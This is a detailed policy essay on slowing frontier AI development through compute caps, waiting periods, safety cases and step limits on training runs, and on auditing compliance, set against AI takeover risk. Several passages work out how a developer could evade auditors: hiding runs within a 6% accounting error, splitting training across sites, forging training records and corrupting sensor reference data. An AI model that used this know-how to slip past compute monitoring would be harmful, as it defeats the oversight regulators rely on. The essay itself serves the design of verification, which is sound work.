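A cap on research compute restrains the work a company can continue while it waits to start a large run. Larsen and Dean would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, which they define as work with any positive effect on capabilities. This research includes experiments, making or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research.

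The formula Tadepalli uses, in which progress rises with compute to the power 0.45, gives a similar answer. If a company cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, to 15%, progress would fall to 52% of its former speed ((15/64)^0.45), so a year's work would take 1.9 years. The formula leaves out the effect of having less compute for the training runs themselves, so the true slowdown could be greater.

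Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable. A purely national cap could not last much longer than that. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted completely.

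How a company uses the freed computing power can also affect the risk of catastrophe. Larsen and Dean's example gives most of it to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead models a company that takes compute from its customers and uses it for safety research. In this model, doing the safety work early in the period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

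If Gan is right, safety research matters much more than delay. But the starting risks are inputs to the model, and the result depends on the assumption that giving safety research more compute reliably reduces the danger. Someone who doubts that money and chips can solve alignment quickly has more reason to favor delay.

A cap on research compute also leaves an overhang. Larsen and colleagues note that when the cap ended, a company could move the chips back to capabilities research, causing a spike in progress. A waiting period leaves finished models that researchers have not yet used, and a limit on pretraining loss leaves unused algorithms. Algorithms are easier to steal than chips or finished models, and a research cap has the advantage that researchers discover fewer of them.

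### How far to trust the estimates

Gould and Bostock's results agree with Lifland's partly because both come from the same model. Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. He also assumed, generously, that the waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so its effect could be smaller.

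The model takes compute growth of about 180% a year as given and assumes that AI systems rapidly acquire research taste, the judgment to choose good experiments. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves slowly at one part of that judgment, the ability to tell whether a gain on a test reflects real value. This skill is hard to train because nobody can score it easily. The change delayed the predicted date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

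That 20-month shift is at least four times the estimated effect of the waiting period. A wrong assumption about research taste would move the date both with and without the rule, so it doesn't make the estimated delay as uncertain as the date. But if AI contributes less to research, a waiting period that keeps the newest model out of research achieves less. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for the growth in research compute.

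*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this idea to its limit. In its model, algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can do. It makes no difference which AI helps the researchers, and a waiting period would have no effect. A cap on the growth of research compute would slow progress for as long as it lasted. Limiting research to a fixed 15% of the stock of chips would cause a one-time delay, because that share would grow as fast as the stock.

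The research cap is the safer choice for someone unsure how much AI contributes to research, because compute matters in all these models. However, the AI Futures Project expects a constant cap to delay development mostly at fairly low levels of capability, and it would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety. A waiting period causes most of its delay at higher levels of capability. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project therefore slightly prefer the cap but would ideally use both.

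### Requiring a safety case

The rules discussed so far all limit something that can be counted. Pacing by safety case instead requires a developer to argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors reject the argument, the developer must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

The appeal of limiting assessed risk is that developers slow down only when there is a reason to. In August, the AI Futures Project called such a limit its best guess at the ideal system, because it would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient algorithm or for withdrawing a misbehaving model. As an illustration, it suggested an average limit of about 1% per company per month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. For three companies over a year and a half, that compounds to about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group still considered this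 an improvement on the 75% risk it assumed for development at full speed.

By November, the group's emphasis had changed. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that the method slows development too late. He compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, without knowing how well the brakes work. Rules about dangerous deployments also miss other dangers, such as thieves stealing a company's algorithms even if it never deployed the model.

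His other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects that dangerous work would go ahead with official approval. Regulators could also favor some companies over others, which is harder to do with a numerical cap. As a stopgap, he would keep models less than six months old out of AI research, cut research compute sharply, or do both.

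These objections seem right about safety cases as the *only* way of slowing development, but they are weaker against a step limit that requires a safety case at each step. With threefold steps, an auditor who wrongly approves a model has allowed at most a threefold increase in compute before the next test. A single mistake therefore does less damage, though the auditor's judgment is no more reliable. Auditors would still need a fixed rule for refusing the next step, or they would give in to the pressure Westover describes and approve one step after another.

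The policy institute IFP proposes a conditional approach that falls between a cap and a safety case. Experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, and crossing one would trigger incentives to move resources to safer work. This avoids slowing down too soon, but Westover's point about braking distance applies here too.

### Combining the rules

A waiting period fits well with a step limit because one delay can serve both. A rule could give testers 60 days with a new model before the developer may start its next run or use the model for research. With threefold steps, this would also slow growth in raw compute slightly, to about fourfold a year.

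A research cap and a step limit each restrict something the other doesn't. Suppose a company spends 64% of its compute on research, including a tenth of that, or 6.4% of the total, on final runs. If research were capped at 15% of its compute, the company could stop its experiments and put the whole 15% into one run, which would then get 2.3 times as much compute as before. A step limit can forbid that run if the increase is larger than the limit allows. The research cap also slows the search for better methods, which a step limit doesn't restrict. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends combining the two, with a cap on individual runs as a backstop to the cap on research.

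Most of these combinations depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a waiting period needs audited compute records, because a company could otherwise run the new model on unmonitored chips.

| Rule | Large runs | Research | Internal use of new models | Combined with a step limit |
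|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Limits each increase | Not restrained | Restrained only if tests must come first | |
| Freeze on larger runs | Stops all increases | Not restrained | Not restrained | The step limit controls the catch-up when the freeze ends |
| Waiting period | Not restrained | Slowed, because it must use older models | Barred for capabilities research during the wait | One delay gives time to test before both research use and the next run |
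| Cap on research compute | Limited only by the total allowance | Restrained directly | Restrained when it serves capabilities research | The step limit stops a company from putting its allowance into one huge run |
| Safety case | Stopped if auditors reject the case | Stopped if all development must halt | Restrained if the case must cover it | Auditors review a case at each step, so one mistake allows only a limited increase |

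## Checking that a developer kept to the limit

Suppose a developer's last tested run used 10²⁶ operations and a rule allows twofold steps. To show that its next run complied, the developer has to establish four facts:

1. The last tested run used 10²⁶ operations.
2. The new run used no more than 2×10²⁶.
3. The developer did no larger run out of the auditor's sight.
4. The tests took place after the old run ended and before the new one began.

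Training records can support the reported sizes of the two runs, and dated test results can support the order of events. Because no record can show directly that a hidden run never happened, an auditor has to find every group of chips that could have carried one out and establish what those chips were doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks this problem into parts. Inspectors check that a developer's declarations of its computing are accurate and that the declared work follows the rules. They also look for undeclared work in known data centers and for undeclared clusters. A developer that wants to cheat will choose the part where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would detect a false training record 95% of the time but an undeclared cluster only 30% of the time, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30%.

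Inspectors count chips because the other inputs are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up little physical space. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which come from a supply chain that a few companies dominate.

A complete pause would be easier to check than a step limit. AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference, meaning running finished models, so that any training would be a violation. Under a step limit, training is legal and the auditor has to measure it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers this more technically demanding, but a step limit lets some training continue.

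### The developer's own report

The least intrusive method is for the developer to publish the size and dates of each large run, along with the tests that followed. This needs no new technology and would give outsiders information they mostly lack now. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, for example, spans a factor of ten, which is too wide to check a twofold limit.

A report is more credible if lying in it carries a serious penalty. Larsen and Dean would start by adding compute figures to the safety frameworks that companies publish under the California law SB 53, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel where false reporting carries real liability. They expect a chief executive and board who face that liability to check the figures carefully themselves. But executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them.

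Whistleblowers provide some protection against both. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 50 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%, compared with 40% if only 10 people know. As AI agents do more of the launching and supervising of training, fewer people need to know about a run.

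### Audited logs of chip-hours

In November 2026, Lifland proposed that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. He calls the verified reports "verified compute allocation disclosures". Larsen and Dean published a detailed design for them a week later.

Each company would keep a database of all its computing, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). Each entry would include the type of chip, the time, and details that depend on the kind of work.

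| Kind of work | What else the company logs |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The owner, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
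| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, and the work that it monitors |

For the last three kinds, the company would also keep transcripts, except where it has promised not to retain the data.

The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would also estimate how much compute sat idle because of downtime, spare machines or new racks not yet in use (7% in Larsen and Dean's example).

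A disclosure might appear every two weeks. It would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.

That sample could have a high chance of including a mislabeled training run. Suppose the honest projects in this category use 4% of the company's compute, and the mislabeled run uses another 1%. The run then makes up a fifth of the category, and 30 draws would have a 99.9% chance of including it (1 − 0.8³⁰). The auditor would still have to recognize it from the description and the code. The sample would also miss a run that the company had logged as customer service or idle time.

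According to Lifland, an auditor has to verify that the visible compute went where the company says and that there is no other compute. Larsen and Dean worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, and they want companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

A step limit makes the classification easier because the auditor only has to identify the training runs and the models they produced. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a project counts as safety or capabilities research, a distinction Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define.

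But chip-hours alone do not give the size of a run. At 40% utilization, meaning 40% of peak speed, 70 million H100-hours amount to 10²⁶ operations, but at 20% they amount to half as many. Uncertainty about utilization can therefore be as large as the whole permitted step, so the auditor needs a second estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens. If these imply 1.2×10²⁶ operations, the run should take about 84 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. If the log shows 168 million hours, either the chips ran at half the expected efficiency or the company did not report half of the training. According to Baker and colleagues, working out the best achievable utilization for a given job is an open research problem.

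Companies already need logs of this kind to manage their chips, so only the audit would be new. Larsen and Dean argue that their basic version of the audit would not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure.

### Whether a 6% error could hide a run

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for about 2.3 million H100s running all quarter. A company that could hide its use of 6% of a fleet that size would have 138,000 chips to use in secret. At 40% utilization, each chip performs 3.4×10¹⁹ operations a day, so the hidden chips would perform 4.7×10²⁴ a day in total.

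| Last tested run | Twofold limit | Time for the hidden chips to reach the limit | Share of the fleet needed to reach it in 7.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10²⁵ | 6×10²⁵ | 13 days | 0.3% |
| 10²⁶ | 2×10²⁶ | 6 weeks | 1.1% |
| 5×10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 7 months | 5.6% |
| 10²⁷ | 2×10²⁷ | 14 months | 11% |

A 6% error would therefore be enough to hide a run that breaks a twofold limit, unless the last tested run was much larger than most recent ones. The first two rows matter most because they are closest to Anthropic's 2026 models. In the first row, the hidden run would pass the limit in less than one two-week disclosure period. If the hidden chips ran at only 20% utilization, the times in the table would double, but the hidden run in the second row would still take less than three months.

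The same error does much less damage to a cap on research compute. If a company capped at 15% secretly used 21%, the formula from earlier sections suggests that its research would run at 61% of full speed instead of 52%, so the cap would still slow it. A step limit is more vulnerable to this error because it restricts individual runs, and a single run can be a very small share of a company's computing.

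Some of a 6% error would come from thousands of small mistakes, such as misclassified experiments and poor estimates of idle time, so a company would not necessarily have 138,000 connected chips free for a secret run. An auditor enforcing a step limit should therefore focus less on total hours and look for large groups of chips that work together for a long time. If the auditor individually examined every group of more than 5,000 chips, including idle ones, a developer would have to split a hidden run on 138,000 chips into at least 28 pieces. Targeted audits like this could make a step limit enforceable even if the overall accounts stayed somewhat inaccurate.

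### Inspectors inside the company

An inspector who works inside the company can ask why 20,000 chips have been idle for a month and then check the job queue. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this access as covering internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

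Work on embedded evaluation has begun, but it does not involve measuring training runs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models. GovAI's three priorities are monitoring of internal AI agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment. To check a step limit, inspectors would also need access to the job scheduler, the training logs and the contracts for rented computing.

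Inspectors may not get the access they need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on November 16 but says they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. An inspector who sees only selected systems can confirm what the company declared but can't rule out a hidden training run.

The auditor should also be independent of the developer, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to accept a weak explanation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies not to own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. The evaluators should also have full editorial control over their reports.

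Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This suits a step limit because a claim such as "no run since March used more than 2×10²⁶ operations" is precise enough to test.

Using inspectors is also the simplest way to confirm that the tests came before the next training run. They can record a digital fingerprint of the tested checkpoint, watch the tests and compare the date of the results with the run's start date. This is harder for remote evaluators because they can't be sure which model they are testing.

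Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method that would stop a developer from giving evaluators a weaker model than the one it uses. The developer first commits to a particular model and then supplies a cryptographic proof that each answer came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, which may be acceptable for a sample of test questions but not for everyday use. The method covers only answers, so it can't show the size of a training run.

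### Records that let an outsider check a training history

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was the first detailed proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs through checkable records. The developer saves checkpoints, code and data as it trains. An inspector later picks stretches of the run at random, repeats them on trusted chips and checks whether each one leads from one saved checkpoint to the next. If the developer left a large amount of training out of the record, the model's weights will have changed more between some checkpoints than the declared training can explain.

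The amount of training an inspector must repeat depends on how many segments of the record are false. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and 100 of them conceal extra training. An inspector who repeats 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.9³⁰), using 3% of the original run's compute. If only 10 segments are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to repeat about 260 segments to have a 95% chance. The inspector can improve these odds by first choosing the segments in which the model changed most.

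Many of the methods for checking a training run are still being researched. Repeating the training reproduces the original results only approximately, so inspectors must allow for some difference, which a dishonest developer may be able to exploit. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might also fabricate a record of computations it never performed, and list tests for such forgeries among the open problems.

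Developers would also be reluctant to hand over their most valuable secrets. A "trusted cluster" could protect both sides. The inspector would supply and secure the chips, and the developer would control what information leaves the cluster, perhaps just a pass or a fail. No one has yet built such clusters at the scale inspections would require.

Training records also help with models that build on earlier ones. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, then continues training it twice, using another 0.9×10²⁶ each time. Each job is well below a limit of 2×10²⁶, but the final model took 2.8×10²⁶ in total. The rule therefore has to count all the training behind a model, and the record has to show which earlier models it was built from.

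An auditor should count the compute used to train a shared ancestor only once. Suppose a developer trained model A with 4×10²⁵ operations, then trained it further in two directions, with 3×10²⁵ operations each, to make B and C. It then merged B and C into D and trained D with another 2×10²⁵. The total for D is 1.2×10²⁶ operations (4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12). Adding the full totals for B and C would count A twice and give 1.6×10²⁶. The record of a model's training should also list any other model that generated training data for it, although it's less obvious how much of that other model's own training to count.

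Inspectors can verify much about a declared model from its training history, but they still need to account for the chips because the developer could have trained another model without keeping a record.

### Hardware that meters or limits computing

Separate devices can measure what chips are doing without relying on the developer's software. Network taps record samples of the data passing between chips, and other sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The inspector compares these readings with the work the developer declared. Chips that draw more power than that work requires, or declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, could indicate hidden training.

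*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested an external sensor that measures the electric current flowing into a GPU. It can flag undeclared training by comparing the current with reference recordings of permitted work. But if someone has corrupted those recordings, the check can fail without raising an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to secure the recordings as carefully as the sensors. Monitoring millions of GPUs instead of one would also require a very low false-alarm rate.

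The most intrusive option is to build the check into the chip. Secure boot prevents a chip from running unapproved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run a program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. Nvidia and other chipmakers already offer versions of these features. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. In principle, a chip could also sign a certificate for every job it runs, covering the code, the data and the resulting model.

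Current chips are probably not secure enough to check that a developer kept to the limit. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

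*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would enforce a limit themselves. Some would stop after a set number of operations, some would need a renewable license to keep working, and others would connect only to a fixed group of chips. For a step limit, the auditor could issue a license for 2×10²⁶ operations once the tests on the last model were complete. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready to deploy. Licensing would also give the issuer the power to shut down a company's computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcement might require approval from several parties.

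Research on verification is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to work on sensors, repeated training, cryptographic proofs and related methods. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools aren't ready yet, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. A step limit can't rely on a shutdown because it has to leave the data centers running.

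### Training spread over several sites

A run of 2×10²⁶ operations takes about 58,500 H100s for 100 days. If a developer spread the run over 20 sites, each would use fewer than 3,000 chips, and an auditor who examined the sites separately could mistake the run for 20 ordinary jobs.

To account for training runs split across sites, inspectors can add up computing by owner instead of by building. Baker and colleagues treat chips in different places as one cluster if a single organization controls them. They also note that several small violations can add up to a large one, for example if a developer uses some unreported time at known sites and some at a hidden one. To allow for this, inspectors could set the threshold for each kind of violation at half the amount they want to rule out overall. Sites sharing a training run also have to exchange model updates, creating traffic that inspectors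 can look for.

Cloud providers are well placed to help check the limit when a developer rents chips from them. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect developers who split or alter their work to avoid regulation. But if a developer spreads a run across several providers, each sees only part of it, so the providers would have to report to a common auditor.

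Inspectors need a different method to find undeclared clusters. If a register lists the owner and location of every advanced chip, they can visit a random sample. Suppose a country has 5 million registered chips, and a developer has secretly moved 58,500 of them, or 1.2%. About 255 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. One missing chip could be a clerical error, so inspectors would then need to check more. This works only if the register is complete, and no such register covers the chips already in use around the world. Intelligence agencies would still have to find smuggled chips.

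These gaps are less serious for a rule within one country. Large American developers rely on big data centers, known suppliers and thousands of employees, and a government can demand their records. Audited logs, inspectors with full access and reports from cloud companies could probably make it very risky to hide a frontier run, even without new hardware. These measures would not be enough between rival governments, where a state might help its own companies hide the chips.

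### How the task changes with the measure

Inspectors can meter raw compute with the methods above. A limit on effective compute also requires a calculation, and before the run both sides would have to agree on the older training method, the test text and the curve that converts a loss into compute. Without a fixed curve, they could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the developer kept to the limit. The auditor could repeat a few of the small training runs behind the curve to check that the developer had fitted it honestly.

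A limit on pretraining loss needs a common test set that developers never see, because a developer that had the text could inflate its model's loss on it. The developer won't want to hand over its model either, so a trusted cluster or Confidential Computing could run the model on the test set and release only the loss. This is much easier than reconstructing a training history, because the auditor needs only one checkpoint and perhaps a few hours.

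The test works only on models the auditor knows about, because the auditor cannot measure the loss of a hidden one. Even a rule that isn't written in terms of compute would therefore depend on an accurate count of chips.

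## Writing a step limit into a policy, law or treaty

Even if inspectors can measure every training run, a step limit must still specify whose last run counts as the baseline, who may approve the next one and what happens to a developer that proceeds without approval. Drafters of company policies, statutes and treaties all face the same eight choices.

| Choice | Main options | What speaks for each |
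|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The developer's own last tested run, or the industry's largest | An own-run baseline makes each developer test its own methods; an industry baseline lets followers catch up |
| Measure | Raw operations, effective compute, loss or a capability index | Raw operations are easiest to check; the others track ability better |
| Ratio | Twofold to sixfold | Small steps catch skills that appear abruptly; large ones cost less |
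| Minimum interval | A fixed period, or until testers finish | A fixed period is easy to enforce; an open-ended one allows for hard cases |
| Approval | The developer, an outside evaluator or an agency | Developers decide fastest; agencies are the most independent |
| Exceptions | Small runs, emergencies, reckless rivals | Each reduces the burden and opens a way around the rule |
| Penalties | A fixed fine, a share of revenue, a ban on using the model | Fixed fines are simple; the other two grow with what the developer gains |
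| Revision | The legislature, an agency or an automatic schedule | Legislatures have the most authority; agencies and schedules can keep up with the technology |

The evidence on measures and ratios supports limiting each step to a threefold increase in effective compute, with a test partway through. The baseline for measuring that increase is harder to agree on because it determines which companies can compete.

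### Whose last run counts

Suppose the industry's largest tested run used 5×10²⁶ operations and a follower's largest used 5×10²⁴, one hundredth as many. Under a fourfold limit based on its own runs, the follower has to train three intermediate models before it can match the leader's current size, and by then the leader has trained a larger model. If every developer must wait a year between steps and the leader always takes its full fourfold step, the follower never gets past one hundredth of the leader's compute, however much money it raises. With six months between steps, the follower could grow sixteenfold a year, and if chip supplies held the leader to fivefold, the follower would catch up in about four years.

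A limit based on the industry's largest run has the opposite problem, because the follower could go straight to 2×10²⁷ operations, 400 times its last run. Even matching the leader would mean a hundredfold increase. For a skill that improves as steeply as ARC-AGI scores, that increase takes a model from 0.1% success to 91%. The leader's test results would give some idea of what to expect, but the follower uses different data and methods, and its staff have never had to secure or test a model nearly as strong.

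An industry baseline also lets developers build on each other's increases. Suppose three leading companies must each wait six months between their own runs. The first takes a fourfold step and tests the model, the second takes a fourfold step from there, and the third does the same. If they have enough chips, the compute used in the largest training run rises 64-fold in six months without anyone breaking the rule. With this baseline, the minimum interval therefore has to apply to the whole industry.

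A drafter can combine the two baselines:

largest next run = the larger of r × the developer's last tested run and s × the industry's largest tested run

The table uses r = 4 and s = ¼, and gives every run as a share of the industry's largest.

| Developer's last tested run | Next run under an own-run rule | Under an industry rule | Under the combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
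| 1/100 | 1/25 | 4 | 1/4 |
| None | Undefined | 4 | 1/4 |

Under the combined rule, the distant follower reaches the leader's current size in two steps instead of four. Its first step is still 25-fold, so the rule should make it pause to test checkpoints at 4 and 16 times the compute of its last run. The rule also has to cover company acquisitions. Otherwise a follower could buy a small company with a large tested run and claim that company's baseline, even if the people who trained the model had left.

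### Ceilings that rise on a schedule

Some designs have no individual baselines and put every developer under one ceiling that rises over time. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a yearly cycle:

1. Developers register their plans, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them halt the run.
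2. On January 1, the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run.
3. The regulator treats all models that arrive by June 30 as if they had arrived together, and tests them.
4. On December 31, it approves the models that passed for commercial use. Alignment researchers then have a year to study them.
5. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next rise.

A developer that finishes its run in one month gains nothing over one that takes six, so developers have no reason to cut corners to finish sooner. The post doesn't specify how large the yearly increase should be.

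The regulator would also stop overseeing models the size of those from two or three generations earlier, which is risky because algorithms improve. Suppose the ceiling rises from 1 unit of compute to 4 and then 16 over two years, while algorithms become three times as efficient each year. In the third year, anyone could train a 1-unit model without oversight, and it would be as strong as a 9-unit model from the first year. The 4-unit frontier model that needed approval in the second year would be equivalent to 12 first-year units, only a third more.

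One commenter expects the regulator to impose an unlimited pause as superintelligence approaches, since every model would by then be at least somewhat dangerous. Under the post's proposal, model sizes become unrestricted after two generations, which is meant to ensure that an overbearing regulator can do no worse than cause delay. This protection fails in the commenter's scenario because no new generation begins if no model passes, so the restrictions on existing sizes never expire.

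Another commenter asked why the ceiling should jump once a year instead of rising smoothly, or in small weekly or monthly steps, with the time for training and testing still fixed. The post's author replied that smaller gaps between models would make tests designed on one model more valid for the next, but that developers would rush to release each model before it was outdated, and the regulator could no longer compare rival models side by side.

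A proposal on LessWrong goes furthest in this direction. Its two thresholds rise slightly every day to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. Inspectors watch any run above the lower threshold and may pause it. A developer needs the consent of both a supermajority of an expert board and every government that is party to the rules to exceed the higher one. The board can lower both thresholds quickly when someone discovers a more efficient algorithm.

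A fourfold yearly rise works out at 0.38% a day. If the ceiling grows a-fold a year, training takes L years and testing takes t years, a developer that starts at today's ceiling exceeds the largest tested model by a factor of:

a^(L + t)

With fourfold annual growth, runs of seven and a half months and two months of tests, each step is 4^(9.5/12), or 3.0. A daily schedule therefore produces threefold steps, compared with fourfold for a yearly one. The steps get larger if runs or tests take longer, and the ceiling keeps rising whatever the tests find unless someone intervenes.

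A drafter also has to decide which developers the rule covers. Kumar and Manning compared fixed thresholds with thresholds tied to the largest run so far. In April 2025, they forecast that 165 models would be trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), and 81 with more than 10²⁶ (45 to 148). They forecast that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models each year, though the interval runs from 6 to 35.

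If one team can test a model a month, testing 15 models a year would take one or two teams. Under the fixed threshold of 10²⁵, it would take about four teams by 2028, when the median forecast rises by 48 models in a single year. But a threshold tied to the frontier exempts models merely because others have become larger. Kumar and Manning point out that which threshold is better depends partly on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier.

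### Counting training that a model inherits

Drafters have used very different methods to count the training that a model inherits from earlier models. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, another 10²⁴ to generate training data with it, and then 2×10²⁵ to train a small model from scratch on that data.

| What the rule counts | Total for the small model |
|---|---|
| Training and later modifications, as in California | 2×10²⁵ |
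| Training and the generation of synthetic data, as in the EU | 2.1×10²⁵ |
| All computing in the model's history, as in the LessWrong proposal | 1.21×10²⁶ |

The LessWrong proposal traces the chain back to before September 2021, through every base model and every model that may have written training data. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* formalizes a similar idea as a "compute causal graph", the set of computations that could have changed a given output. Counting the whole history closes the loophole, but applied literally it could cover almost any new model, because the public web now contains so much text written by large models. A workable rule could count the whole history only when a developer deliberately trains on another model's output.

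The LessWrong proposal also weights operations by number format, counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2 standard operations and a 4-bit one as 0.7. Without such weights, a developer could inflate its baseline with less demanding low-precision operations, or spend years disputing what counts as an operation.

New York's legislature tried a simpler approach to copied abilities. The first version of the state's law covered any model trained to imitate a frontier model (distillation) if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final text has no such provision.

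### What current law requires

None of the main European and American texts limits how much larger one training run may be than the last. They attach duties to models above a certain size or capability, and let the developer decide whether to train them.

| Text | What triggers it | What it requires | Does it limit growth between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment, tests, security, incident reports | No |
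| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A published safety framework and reports; most duties need over $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | A classified test of cyber ability | Voluntary government access before release | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Training or deploying frontier models | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits | No |
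| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | Superintelligence and its "precursor" traits | A ban, and a pause on advanced development | It would stop growth altogether |

EU rules come closest to a limit expressed as a ratio. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer sets its own trigger points for quick tests during development, based on time, training compute or stage, and makes a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. A developer could choose to test at every threefold increase in compute, but the Code doesn't require this, or a pause in training while the developer waits for results. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do contain a relative threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but it doesn't have to stop training.

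California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The topics do not include whether to start a larger training run.

Even so, a large developer could make a threefold step limit legally binding on itself, without a new statute, by writing it into the framework it publishes under SB 53. The law requires the developer to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. The obligation would be weak. The developer could change the framework as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.7% of the cost of a $140 million training run.

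New York amended its frontier AI law in 2026 to align it with California's. The law now defines large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

A second bill, S. 10456, introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026), would be more useful to someone drafting a step limit. It would direct a state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. If it passed, the office might be able to adopt a step limit by regulation.

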